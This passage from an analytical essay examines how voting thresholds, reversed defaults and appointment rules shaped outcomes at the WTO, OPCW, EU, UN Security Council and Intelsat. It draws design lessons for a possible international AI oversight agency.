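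Renewable terms also gave each government leverage over individual judges, who could not be reappointed without the consent of every state they had ruled against. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* reports that the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of some members but let others take their places. From 2017, the Trump administration refused to fill any vacancies. The Appellate Body fell below three members on 11 December 2019 and has not heard an appeal since. The Biden administration continued the refusal, making it the policy of both American parties.

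The Understanding requires members to fill vacancies "as they arise" but has no procedure for enforcing this against a member that will not agree. Similarly, the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report violations but leaves the timing to a vote.

### Appealing to an empty court

Under Article 16.4, members cannot consider a panel's report for adoption until any appeal is over. If nobody can hear the appeal, it never ends. The loser can therefore keep the report from being adopted just by filing a notice of appeal, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void".

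The winner then has a ruling that it cannot use. It cannot get permission to retaliate without an adopted report, and Article 23 forbids members from deciding for themselves that another member has broken the rules.

This brings back the GATT veto, and in one way makes it easier to use. A government can now block a ruling by filing a single notice of appeal, whereas under the GATT the United States had to object to the Section 337 ruling in public at one meeting after another.

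On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked a proposal by 130 members to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. At the same meeting it itself also appealed to the non-functioning body, against a ruling on some of the tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

Some governments have probably stopped filing complaints. Members brought fewer disputes in 2022 than in any earlier year, and Bown and Mavroidis (2024), in *Things Have Changed*, think the possibility of an appeal into the void must have played a part. A low count for one year could have other causes, but the nine complaints that governments abandoned under the GATT suggest that this cause is real.

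### A court for those who want one

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. Appeals between members go to three arbitrators instead.

The arrangement does not need the consensus of the whole membership because it uses Article 25 of the Understanding, which lets any two members agree to arbitration. The parties promise beforehand to obey the award, so they notify the other members of it but do not need them to adopt it. The ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation then apply, including negative consensus on retaliation. The United States therefore cannot block an award between two MPIA members, although it cannot be forced to join.

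In the first MPIA case, Colombia appealed on 6 October 2022 against a ruling about its duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The arbitrators issued their award 74 days later. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, also describes how Türkiye, which had not joined the MPIA, agreed with the EU to use arbitration for two disputes. Each had brought one dispute against the other, so both could gain from a binding result. Compliance can still be slow. Colombia told members only in late 2025 that it had removed the last elements that broke the rules.

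MPIA membership has grown from 19 to 34, counting the EU as one, according to the list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). Japan, the United Kingdom, Malaysia and Viet Nam have joined. India and the United States have not, and the absence of the United States matters most. In *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, Pelc examined members' trade policies from before the MPIA began and concluded that governments joined mainly so they could bring their own challenges. If so, a state that cares more about protecting its own measures than about challenging others' has little reason to join.

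The MPIA is the kind of "coalition of the willing" that Maggi and Morelli described. It works for trade because two governments can settle a dispute over potatoes without anyone else's help. It would be harder to limit a dangerous technology this way, because the state that stays out may be the one the others most need to restrain.

### Had the judges gone too far?

The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted. Article 3.2 of the treaty forbids this, saying that rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. In October 2026 the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In an earlier report, quoted in FreightWaves' *US steps up campaign to reset WTO Appellate Body*, American trade officials argued that the Appellate Body had turned the WTO into "a forum for litigation".

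Negative consensus makes this complaint more serious. Under the GATT, a government that thought a panel had misread the treaty could block adoption of its report. After 1995, such a report became binding unless the winning government agreed to reject it, and later panels could build on its reading of the treaty. The members had removed the loser's veto without adding much to replace it.

Three-quarters of the members can still overrule the judges for future cases by adopting a binding interpretation of the treaty, but Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, points out that they have never done so. He argues that members failed to make new rules while the judges were so active, which made it look as if the judges were writing the law and fed the backlash. On this account, the trouble came from setting a high threshold for governments to act while letting the judges' rulings take effect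 almost automatically. The United States could block the appointment of judges on its own, even though it would have needed well over a hundred allies to correct a ruling.

Most other members oppose blocking appointments, whether or not they agree with the complaint. Colombia, speaking for the 132 members that now sponsor the proposal to fill the vacancies, argues that members have a duty to make appointments even while they discuss reform. Peter Van den Bossche, a former member of the Appellate Body, calls its paralysis "a major governance failure" in *Can the WTO Dispute Settlement System Be Revived?* (2023).

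Some evidence supports the American complaint about particular rulings. Pahis finds that the arbitrators in the Colombian case departed from the Appellate Body's precedents on duties against unfairly cheap imports, and that part of their reasoning matched what the United States had argued for years. But this also shows that new judges could correct old ones. By keeping the seats empty, the United States gave up the chance to get such corrections from the Appellate Body itself, and it stopped appeals unrelated to its complaint.

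### The position in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the proposal to fill the vacancies failed for the 102nd time. Its 132 sponsors make up about four-fifths of the membership, so it would pass under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule.

At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States objected, but Article 6.1 lets it do so only once, so Brazil will get its panel if it repeats the request. If the United States then loses, it can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and Brazil will have no adopted ruling.

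WTO members are discussing reforms, including one that would make panel reports final. This would end appeals into the void, because reports would go straight to adoption by negative consensus, but nobody could correct a panel's mistakes. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years and warn that many reform proposals would weaken appeals.

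### Protecting the appointments

The drafters had already made sure that neither side could block appointments to a panel. If the two sides cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, Article 8.7 lets either of them ask the WTO's Director-General to choose, so panels have kept working throughout the crisis. A similar rule for the Appellate Body, or one that kept judges in office until they were replaced, would have stopped a single state from emptying it.

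This would not have settled the American grievance, and a powerful state with no way to influence a court may ignore its rulings. A long single term would have been a reasonable compromise, because it would let governments influence the choice of a judge but not punish the judge afterwards. A vote by a large majority could then settle appointments when consensus failed.

Blocking a budget can have the same effect as blocking appointments. The Appellate Body's expenses come out of the WTO's general budget, so a state able to hold up that budget could have left the court without money even with all seven seats filled. The OPCW avoided this danger in 2018 because its members could pass the budget by a two-thirds vote.

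An AI agency could have the same problem with inspections. Its charter might let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objected, yet require consensus to appoint the chief inspector or pay the staff. A state that wanted to avoid inspection could then block the appointment or the funding, even if it couldn't win the vote on the inspection itself.

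## Can a rule be hard to abuse and still fast?

Drafters who want an agency to act quickly without letting a bare majority do as it likes can reverse the default, as the WTO did with negative consensus, or set a time limit, rather than change the size of the majority. Governments have tried milder versions of these ideas for weapons inspections, budget fines, sanctions and satellite contracts.

### Inspections that go ahead unless 31 states object

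An OPCW member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, it sends the request to the OPCW Council and the Director-General at the same time, naming the site and explaining its suspicion. If the request is complete, the Director-General starts preparing the inspection at once.

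The OPCW Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes 31 votes from members who consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state can take part in the decision. If both have seats, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, so any nine of them can prevent the Council from stopping the inspection by abstaining or staying away.

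The accused state cannot refuse the inspectors, but it can slow them down:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The Director-General tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| Within 24 hours of landing | The state accepts the proposed boundary of the site or offers a different one |
| Up to 72 hours after the team reaches the state's boundary | The two sides negotiate; if they fail to agree, the state's boundary stands |
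| Within 108 hours of landing | The team gets access inside the boundary that the requesting state asked for |

The state therefore has up to five days to prepare. *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2006) cites experts who think this is too short to remove every trace of a chemical weapon from the equipment that made it. While inspectors wait to enter, they can watch vehicles leaving the site and sample air and soil just outside it. Once they are inside, the state can still cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is innocent.

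Most of the protection against abuse comes after the inspection, when the OPCW Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one and can consider charging that state some of the cost.

### Why no state has asked for one

As of December 2026, no challenge inspection has taken place. Mathews (2006) recalls in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year.

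The voting rule is unlikely to be the reason. When Syria joined the treaty in 2013, the OPCW Council gave members an even stronger power. If a member identified a site as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, inspectors were to visit it as soon as possible, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not stop such a visit. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that members never used this power either.

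The main obstacles seem to be the risks for the state that requests an inspection. In 2003 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding chemical weapons but did not request an inspection. Asada suggests four reasons. Inspectors might find nothing, and the public would take that as proof of innocence. Iran might demand an inspection in return. The request might expose American intelligence sources, and the United States had to consider its wider relations with Iran. A demand from Iran was a particular problem because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and a refusal would break the treaty.

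*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) proposes that several states make a request together, to spread the risk of retaliation. Greengarden also expects the OPCW Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. This is doubtful, because the voting rule makes any request hard to block, including a spiteful one. When the Council set Syria a deadline in July 2020, 12 of the 41 members voted against or abstained. If the same 12 had declined to block a Syrian request to inspect an American site, the inspection would have gone ahead.

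In Syria, governments relied instead on special missions that the Director-General had arranged with the Syrian government. According to Trapp, they feared that a formal inspection was too risky politically and that a failed one would damage the procedure. But the missions could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Members had never negotiated the missions' terms, which made it easier to accuse the missions of bias.

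Inspections by agreement could also be slow. In January 2017 the OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of a visit to a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus. Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the original notice. They found no sign of a violation on that visit or the next. In April 2018 the United States and its allies struck the centre with 76 missiles. Greengarden argues that governments with intelligence good enough to bomb a building could have asked inspectors to search it first. But American officials believed that much of Syria's stock was somewhere else, and a challenge inspection is of little use to a state that does not know where to look.

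In May 2026, after the change of government in Syria, an OPCW team found chemical munitions there that the old government had never declared. They included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a Damascus suburb, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

An unused power may still deter cheating, since a government cannot be sure that nobody will ever use it. Britain has argued that the deterrent would work better if states requested inspections fairly regularly. India replied that entering another's house should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". Developing countries generally see a challenge inspection as a last resort after consultations, while the EU points out that the treaty encourages consultations but does not require them.

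In 2000 South Africa suggested a compromise: a purely technical inspection to clear up uncertainties without the political weight of a challenge. Britain had made a similar proposal in 1989 that would have let a state request an inspection without alleging a violation. Developing countries rejected the British proposal, partly because they did not want more inspections of their industry. As Asada notes, the IAEA's members agreed to a comparable system for nuclear sites in 1997. Such inspections would make it politically easier for a state to ask for one, which no change to the voting rule can do.

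### Fines that stand unless ministers reject them

In November 2003 the European Commission asked finance ministers to take tougher steps against France and Germany, the euro area's two largest economies, whose budget deficits had exceeded the EU's limit of 3% of GDP. The proposals did not win a qualified majority, so both countries avoided those steps.

In 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the EU adopted reverse qualified majority voting for penalties against euro-area governments that break the budget rules. If the Commission recommends that a government pay a deposit or a fine, the penalty takes effect unless the other euro-area governments reject it by a qualified majority within ten days. The accused government has no vote. Rejection requires governments with at least 65% of the population concerned, so a few large states that could have blocked a penalty under the old rule can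 now usually keep it in force.

The 2011 regulation reversed the default for the penalty but not for every earlier step. Ministers must still find that a government has failed to correct its deficit, and the EU's main treaty requires an ordinary qualified majority for that finding. In a separate 2012 treaty, euro-area governments promised to back the Commission at the earlier stages too, unless a qualified majority of them opposed it.

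The new rule had its clearest test in 2016. Ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, which exposed Spain to a fine of up to about €2 billion. The Commission then recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economic conditions and both countries' reforms, and the ministers let that recommendation stand. The reversed default led to no fine because the Commission did not want to impose one. No government is known to have paid a fine for an excessive deficit under this rule.

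### Sanctions that return unless the Security Council stops them

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council resolution 2231 lifted the UN's sanctions but gave the participants a way to bring them back, known as the snapback. If a participant notifies the Council that it believes Iran has seriously broken its commitments, the sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief.

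Normally Russia or China could veto new sanctions on Iran. Under the snapback, the old sanctions return unless the Security Council passes a resolution to continue relief, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States can veto. Even a vote of 14 to 1 for relief would fail if one of those three cast the vote against. The United Kingdom or France could therefore start the process and ensure its result without any other state's support.

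France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day snapback process on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on 9 September, but the three governments considered it insufficient.

The Security Council voted on 19 September on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief. Four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted for it, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. That proposal also failed, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security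 Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

The nine opponents of relief had just enough votes to impose the same sanctions in the usual way, but Russia or China could have vetoed them. In this case, the reversed default let a majority prevail over the objection of two permanent members. But it would also have imposed the sanctions if only one permanent member had opposed relief.

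Russia and China disputed the procedure as well as the policy. Russia saw "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for the snapback and called the three European governments themselves "chronic violators" of the deal. On this view, a party that has broken an agreement cannot use its penalty clause. China blamed the crisis on the United States, which had left the deal in 2018, and pointed to disagreement within the Council over whether anyone had validly started the process. The United Kingdom answered that a participant only has to notify the Council of what it "believes" to be serious non-performance.

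If the United Kingdom has described the test correctly, a dispute over who broke the deal first could not stop the countdown. The Russian objection still exposes a gap in the resolution, which named nobody to decide whether a notification was valid. The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disputed its right to do so, the Council's president took no action, and most governments ignored the attempt.

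In 2025 Russia took the same approach. After the second vote its representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," and argued that resolution 2231 would simply expire on 18 October. The United Kingdom replied that every UN member had to apply the sanctions. A reversed default can decide the outcome of a vote, but Russia and China can still refuse to enforce it.

### A threshold that falls after 60 days

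Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, kept the usual rule that a proposal fails without enough votes, but lowered the threshold over time. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but according to Forethought, it gave up some control because it wanted the good publicity of an international project.

Under Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, an important decision needed the American vote plus 12.5% of the total vote from other members. If the proposal had not passed after 60 days, the extra support needed fell to 8.5%. The United States began with 61% of the vote, western European countries had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan shared the remaining 8.5%. The United States therefore needed the support of at least one European country at first, but after 60 days it could go ahead with only Canada, Australia and Japan.

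If the Europeans stood together, they could delay a decision by two months but could not prevent it. This gave them time to bargain, although the United States had less reason to make concessions as the deadline approached. The American veto had no time limit. It is unclear how often a decision had to wait for the lower threshold. Intelsat's permanent agreements later replaced this arrangement with a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions.

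### Who has to find the votes, and what a mistake costs

The table runs from the least costly mistake to the most costly, on a rough judgement.

| Design | Who must assemble a majority | Deadline | Cost of a wrongful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Opponents: 31 of 41 | 12 hours | Some days of disruption and perhaps some lost secrets |
| Intelsat contract or budget | Supporters: the United States plus 12.5%, then 8.5% | 60 days until the threshold falls | Money spent on a system that some members did not want |
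| EU budget fine | Opponents: a qualified majority of the other euro-area governments | 10 days | Up to 0.2% of a year's GDP, taken from a government already short of money |
| Iran snapback | Opponents: 9 of 15, with no veto | 30 days | Sanctions on a whole country, with no end date |

Opponents of an EU fine face a lighter burden than opponents of the snapback, who must also win over every permanent member. The decision is therefore hardest to block where a mistake would do the most harm. A cautious drafter would have done the opposite, but in the 2015 negotiations the United States and its European allies were giving up sanctions that they could never have restored over a Russian or Chinese veto. Without the snapback, they might not have agreed to lift them.

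Reversing a default also gives more power to whoever can start the process. Any OPCW member can request an inspection, but none has. Only the Commission can propose a budget fine, and in 2016 it proposed a fine of zero. Three European governments did use the snapback, shortly before their right to it expired. In each case, the important decision came before any vote. Drafters should therefore think as carefully about who can start an automatic measure as about how many votes are needed to stop it.

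A simple calculation shows why the cost of a mistake should affect the default. Suppose a state faces an accusation that has probability *p* of being true. Let *D* be the harm from leaving a real cheat alone and *W* the harm from acting against an innocent state. If nobody can assemble a majority either way, acting is better than doing nothing when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which is the same as *p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*). Say that *D* is 20. A wrongful inspection might cost 1, so inspecting by default makes sense if the accusation has more than about a 5% chance of being true. Wrongful sanctions might cost 30, so imposing them by default makes sense only above 60%. An accusation with a 20% chance of being true would justify an automatic inspection but not automatic sanctions.

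A second advantage of inspections is that they produce evidence. If 20 of 100 such accusations are true, and inspectors catch 60% of cheats and never wrongly find a state guilty, they will expose 12 cheats. Among the other 88 states, the share of cheats falls from 20% to 9%. The agency can then vote on penalties for the 12 with much better information. Sanctioning all 100 at once would have punished 80 innocent states and revealed little about which ones they were.

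How a measure ends also matters. An inspection is over when the team goes home, but ending the restored sanctions on Iran takes a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto. The snapback put the burden of getting a resolution passed on those who wanted to keep sanctions relief, and that burden stayed with them after the sanctions returned. A drafter could avoid this by making an automatic penalty expire after a few months unless a majority renewed it. Proposals to give the head of an AI agency temporary powers rest on a similar idea.

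The case for automatic inspections is weaker when inspectors might see something valuable, because a leak can't be undone. An AI developer could lose far more from a leaked training method than from a week's disruption, so an AI agency would need strong rules on what inspectors may see and copy. It would also need shorter deadlines than the OPCW's, because a developer could delete records of a training run in minutes, whereas chemical residue can survive five days of cleaning.

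## Do high thresholds prevent abusive decisions?

The usual argument for a high threshold is that it stops a majority from abusing its power. This is hard to check. Governments seldom propose measures they expect to be voted down, so an abuse that the threshold prevented usually leaves no record.

Suppose some members of a 35-state board want to bring 20 unfounded accusations over a decade. Twelve could win a simple majority, but only four could win 24 votes. If the sponsors predict the votes correctly, they will bring 12 accusations under the lower threshold and four under the higher one, and win every vote in both cases. The higher threshold would prevent eight abuses, but nobody could tell this from the voting record.

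Better evidence would come from a case in which the same governments voted on much the same proposal under two different rules, and someone outside the dispute later judged whether the proposal was justified. Something close to this happened at the OPCW in 2002, when its members voted twice in about a month on whether to remove the agency's first Director-General, José Bustani.

### One campaign, two counts

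Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in 1997. In May 2000 members renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him out. An American official told the Arms Control Association that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy. Washington first quietly asked Brazil to arrange his departure. When that failed, it sent every member a list of 30 complaints, including financial mismanagement and low staff morale. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, the American delegation added that he did not seem to consider himself accountable to member states.

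Bustani had another explanation. He said he had insisted on the same inspections for every country, including the United States, and had angered Washington by encouraging Iraq to join the treaty. An American official called the claim about Iraq "silly".

In March the United States asked the OPCW Council to call on Bustani to resign. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five (Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia) voted against, 18 abstained and one was absent. The motion needed 28 votes, so it failed, as the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2002) confirms. *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), published in the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, wrongly describes the motion as carried.

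Two Brazilian motions at the same session also fell short of the threshold. One questioned whether the OPCW Council had the authority to consider the American motion. The other would have set up a committee to review Bustani's work and recommend ways to improve cooperation. The threshold therefore blocked a possible compromise as well as the American motion against Bustani.

The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, and a third of the members agreed. The agency's legal adviser had concluded that the Convention did not provide for ending a Director-General's term early, according to OPCW's *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002). After the required 24-hour wait, Brazil still objected, and on 22 April members voted to dismiss Bustani immediately. The table uses the roll call in OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002).

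| | OPCW Council, March | Conference, April |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Yes votes needed | 28 of 41 | 37 of 55 |
| Result | Fails by 11 | Passes with 11 to spare |
| Under the other body's way of counting | Passes (15 of 22 needed) | Fails by 49 (97 of 145 needed) |

The Conference is much larger than the OPCW Council, but the roll call suggests that the additional voters do not explain the different result. Of the 41 states on the OPCW Council, 18 voted in April to dismiss Bustani, six voted against and 16 abstained (Cameroon did not vote). They had divided almost the same way in March, and under the OPCW Council's rule the proposal would have failed again, ten votes short.

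Bustani needed 25 no votes to survive the vote in the Conference. He got seven, so 18 of the 43 countries that abstained would have had to oppose the United States openly. The same reluctance to take sides had protected him in March.

One weakness of the comparison is that the March motion only invited Bustani to resign. Some members may have abstained because they thought the OPCW Council should not vote on the matter, and they might have voted differently if their votes had decided the outcome.

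The failed motion also helped the campaign to dismiss Bustani. An American spokesman said the March vote had "demonstrated that he can no longer effectively lead". The British government told Parliament that it had voted for dismissal because Bustani had lost the confidence of "a significant number" of the OPCW Council's members (Hansard (2002)). When a motion falls short of the threshold, its sponsors can still cite the votes they won as a reason to try again elsewhere.

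The Conference needs a recommendation from the OPCW Council to appoint a Director-General. If dismissal had required one too, the March vote would have ended the matter. A strict rule in one body gives little protection when another body can take the same decision under an easier rule. Drafters who want to protect an official, or an accused state, need to apply the strict rule to every route to the decision.

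### Was the dismissal abusive?

In 2003 the International Labour Organization's tribunal for international staff ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful because he had no chance to defend himself before an impartial body (Administrative Tribunal, *Judgment No. 2232*).

The complaints could have been true even though the procedure was unlawful. Trevor Findlay, who then ran an arms control research centre in London, thought the American campaign "ham fisted" and blamed the agency's troubles partly on unpaid American dues. But he also thought that its management and transparency left "a lot to be desired". Douglas Scott, the head of a Canadian disarmament group, found no legal grounds for dismissal in the American list of complaints, and traced about a quarter of them to a shortage of money for which the United States was much to blame. The members may have had good reasons to want a new Director-General.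 The abuse was removing him mid-term, on vague grounds and without a fair hearing.

A higher threshold would have protected Bustani whether or not he was a bad manager, because members vote on a dismissal without having to prove anything. A rule that allowed dismissal only for serious misconduct, after a hearing, would have made the outcome depend on his conduct. The two protections can work together, with judges deciding whether there are grounds for dismissal and members then deciding by supermajority whether to dismiss.

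### Does a higher threshold make votes harder to buy?

On the day of the April vote, 30 of the OPCW's 145 members could not vote because they were too far behind on their payments. According to figures in the OPCW's *States Parties in Arrears in the Payment of Their Financial Contributions* (2002), 24 of the 30 could have regained their vote for less than €16,000 each, and Nicaragua needed only €88. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had agreed to pay some members' dues in return for their support. An American official said there was "absolutely nothing" to the stories. Some states reportedly paid in the last days or hours before the vote, but we do not know whether anyone helped them.

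Even if the allegation were true, bought votes probably did not decide the result. With seven votes against, the proposal needed only 14 in favour, so it would have passed without 34 of its 48 supporters.

Statistical evidence is stronger for the UN Security Council, where ten of the 15 members serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, so its sponsors must win over at least four of the ten even when all five permanent members agree. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker compared the aid countries received during their terms with the aid they received at other times. On average, American aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8% when a country joined the council. The effect was larger in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more, and it closely tracked when countries joined and left.

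That pattern is hard to explain by need, because a country does not become poorer when its term starts. But it does not prove that donors exchanged aid for particular votes, since they may also want goodwill, a chance to be heard in private or support in drafting a text.

A higher threshold makes it more expensive to buy a decision, since the buyer needs more votes, but cheaper to buy a blocking minority. Suppose a board of 35 is considering a measure that 15 members support and eight oppose, while 12 are willing to sell their votes. The threshold is a share of all 35 members. The cheapest vote costs 1 unit, the next 2, and so on.

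| Votes needed | Votes the sponsors must buy | Cost | Votes the opponents must buy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 55 |
| 21 | 6 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| 24 | 9 | 45 | 4 | 10 |

With a threshold of 18 votes, a rich state could buy an unfair condemnation of a rival for 6 units. With a threshold of 24, that would cost 45, but a rich state that had broken the rules could buy its own protection for 10. Drafters therefore have to consider which kind of buyer they expect. If the states most likely to break the rules also have the most to spend, a high threshold could make corruption worse.

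The table probably understates how fast prices rise at the highest thresholds, because it doesn't account for members holding out for more, as Buchanan and Tullock described. If the sponsors needed all 12 open members, each could demand nearly the whole value of the decision. A higher threshold therefore raises the price of a decision partly because each potential blocker can charge more.

How votes are counted matters here too. When only yes and no votes count, the sponsors of a two-thirds measure need two fewer yes votes for each opponent they persuade to abstain. An abstention may also take less inducement than a yes vote, because the abstaining government never has to defend the proposal at home. Under the OPCW Council's rule, persuading an opponent to abstain gains the sponsors nothing.

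A state can put pressure on every member at once, without buying individual votes, by threatening to withhold its funding. The United States provided over a fifth of the OPCW's budget in 2002 and had reportedly threatened to stop paying if Bustani stayed. Such a threat is no harder to make when the voting threshold is higher. Spreading contributions more widely would do more to weaken it than raising the threshold.

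### When a threshold prolongs the harm

The Bustani case concerned a decision to act. When members must vote to lift an existing measure, a high threshold makes the measure harder to remove instead of protecting its target.

The Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. After the war, resolution 687 set out Iraq's obligations, but the Council's five permanent members disagreed about which ones Iraq had to meet before sanctions could end. Lifting the embargo required a new Council decision, so any one of the five could keep it in force by vetoing that decision. The American lawyer David Caron, writing in 1993, called this a "reverse veto".

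In *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions*, Graham-Brown (1995) described the dispute while it was going on. Under one paragraph of the resolution, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would lapse once Iraq had met the requirements on weapons and on a compensation fund. Another paragraph made the ban on selling goods to Iraq depend on the government's "policies and practices" and on compliance with all relevant resolutions. France, Russia and China thought Iraq was close to meeting the terms for selling oil. The United States and Britain wanted it to comply with every relevant resolution first. Some members thought these included one on how Iraq treated its own people, which had no precise test for compliance.

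American officials said they did not think Iraq's government could survive if it stopped repressing its population. If they were right, Iraq's rulers could get the sanctions lifted only by risking their own power, so they had little reason to comply.

Both sides had interests of their own. France and Russia were discussing new oil fields in Iraq, and Iraq owed Russia large debts. The American and British distrust of Iraq had some basis, since Iraqi troops had moved towards Kuwait in October 1994 and the chief UN weapons inspector still doubted Iraq's account of its biological and chemical programmes. He had also reported that a system for monitoring Iraq's weapons was in place, so both sides could cite him. Under the voting rule, whoever wanted the sanctions to continue prevailed. The sanctions ended in 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam Hussein's government.

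### How much harm did the sanctions do?

The best-known evidence comes from a 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. It indicated that in the centre and south of Iraq, which the government controlled, deaths before age five had risen from 56 per 1,000 in 1984–89 to about 131 in 1994–99 (MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999)). In the Kurdish north, the rate started higher, at 80, but rose only to 90 in the early 1990s. The north was under the same UN sanctions but outside Saddam Hussein's control, so the contrast helped those who blamed his government for much of the suffering. In late 1993, the government had also abandoned talks on a plan for limited oil sales and held out for a full lifting of sanctions.

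Estimates of the deaths varied widely. Richard Garfield, a public health researcher, compared more than two dozen studies and put the most likely number of excess deaths among young children at 227,000 between 1990 and March 1998, according to The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions*. A later medical article, *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 for 1991–98, which covers the effects of the 1991 war as well as the sanctions, and another of no more than 68,000 for 1991–96.

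In 2017 two researchers at the London School of Economics found no evidence that child mortality in Iraq had been unusually high between 1991 and 2003. They called the earlier figures a "masterful fraud" by the Iraqi government to get the sanctions lifted (LSE (2017)). *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (Ali and Shah (2000)) reports that the survey's interviewers questioned about 23,000 women in the centre and south in cooperation with the Iraqi authorities. Those authorities had an interest in the answers. The advocacy group GICJ defends the survey in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*.

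It would be wrong, then, to repeat the figure of half a million dead children as fact, but the objection to the reverse veto does not depend on it. An embargo on a country that depended on selling oil was bound to hurt ordinary people to some degree, and the Security Council could not end it even when most of its permanent members thought Iraq had nearly met the terms for selling oil again.

### Making a measure easier to end

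The rule for ending a measure can differ from the rule for starting it. The next table shows how much support is enough to keep a restriction in force under various rules. The first three rows assume a 35-member board where imposing the restriction takes 24 votes, a threshold based on all members.

| How the restriction ends | Support that keeps it in force |
|---|---|
| 24 members vote to lift it | 12 members |
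| 18 members vote to lift it | 18 members |
| It expires unless 24 members renew it | 24 members |
| The Security Council votes to lift it | One permanent member |

Under the first rule, a restriction can continue with half the support it needed at the start. Only the third rule requires the sponsors to keep their majority.

Galbraith (2015) argues in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that the veto makes resolutions hard to correct, and that this makes members wary of passing them. One remedy is an expiry date, such as the one-year limit on sanctions that the Security Council adopted in 2001. But an expiry date lets one permanent member end a measure that everyone else still wants, by vetoing its renewal. Russia ended the joint UN-OPCW investigation in Syria this way in 2017.

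Galbraith's preferred remedy is a "trigger termination", a clause that lets someone other than the Security Council end a measure. The drafters choose who can use the clause, what they must find first, and how long the measure continues afterward. In 1995 the Security Council arranged for sanctions imposed over the wars in the former Yugoslavia to end a fixed time after the UN Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed a peace agreement. This meant no member could prolong the sanctions by raising a new demand. The snapback on Iran was the same type of trigger, but it ended relief from sanctions.

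Galbraith thinks the Security Council should use more of these clauses but should not usually let a single state trigger them. She suggests that the power could go to two permanent members, for example, or to a majority of the Council. If resolution 687 had let any two permanent members end the oil embargo, France and Russia could probably have done so in the mid-1990s. The United States and Britain would have foreseen this in 1991 and might have refused the clause. A trigger that depended on a report from the weapons inspectors would have been easier for both sides to accept, although it would have put the inspectors under great pressure.

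### Abuses that never come to a vote

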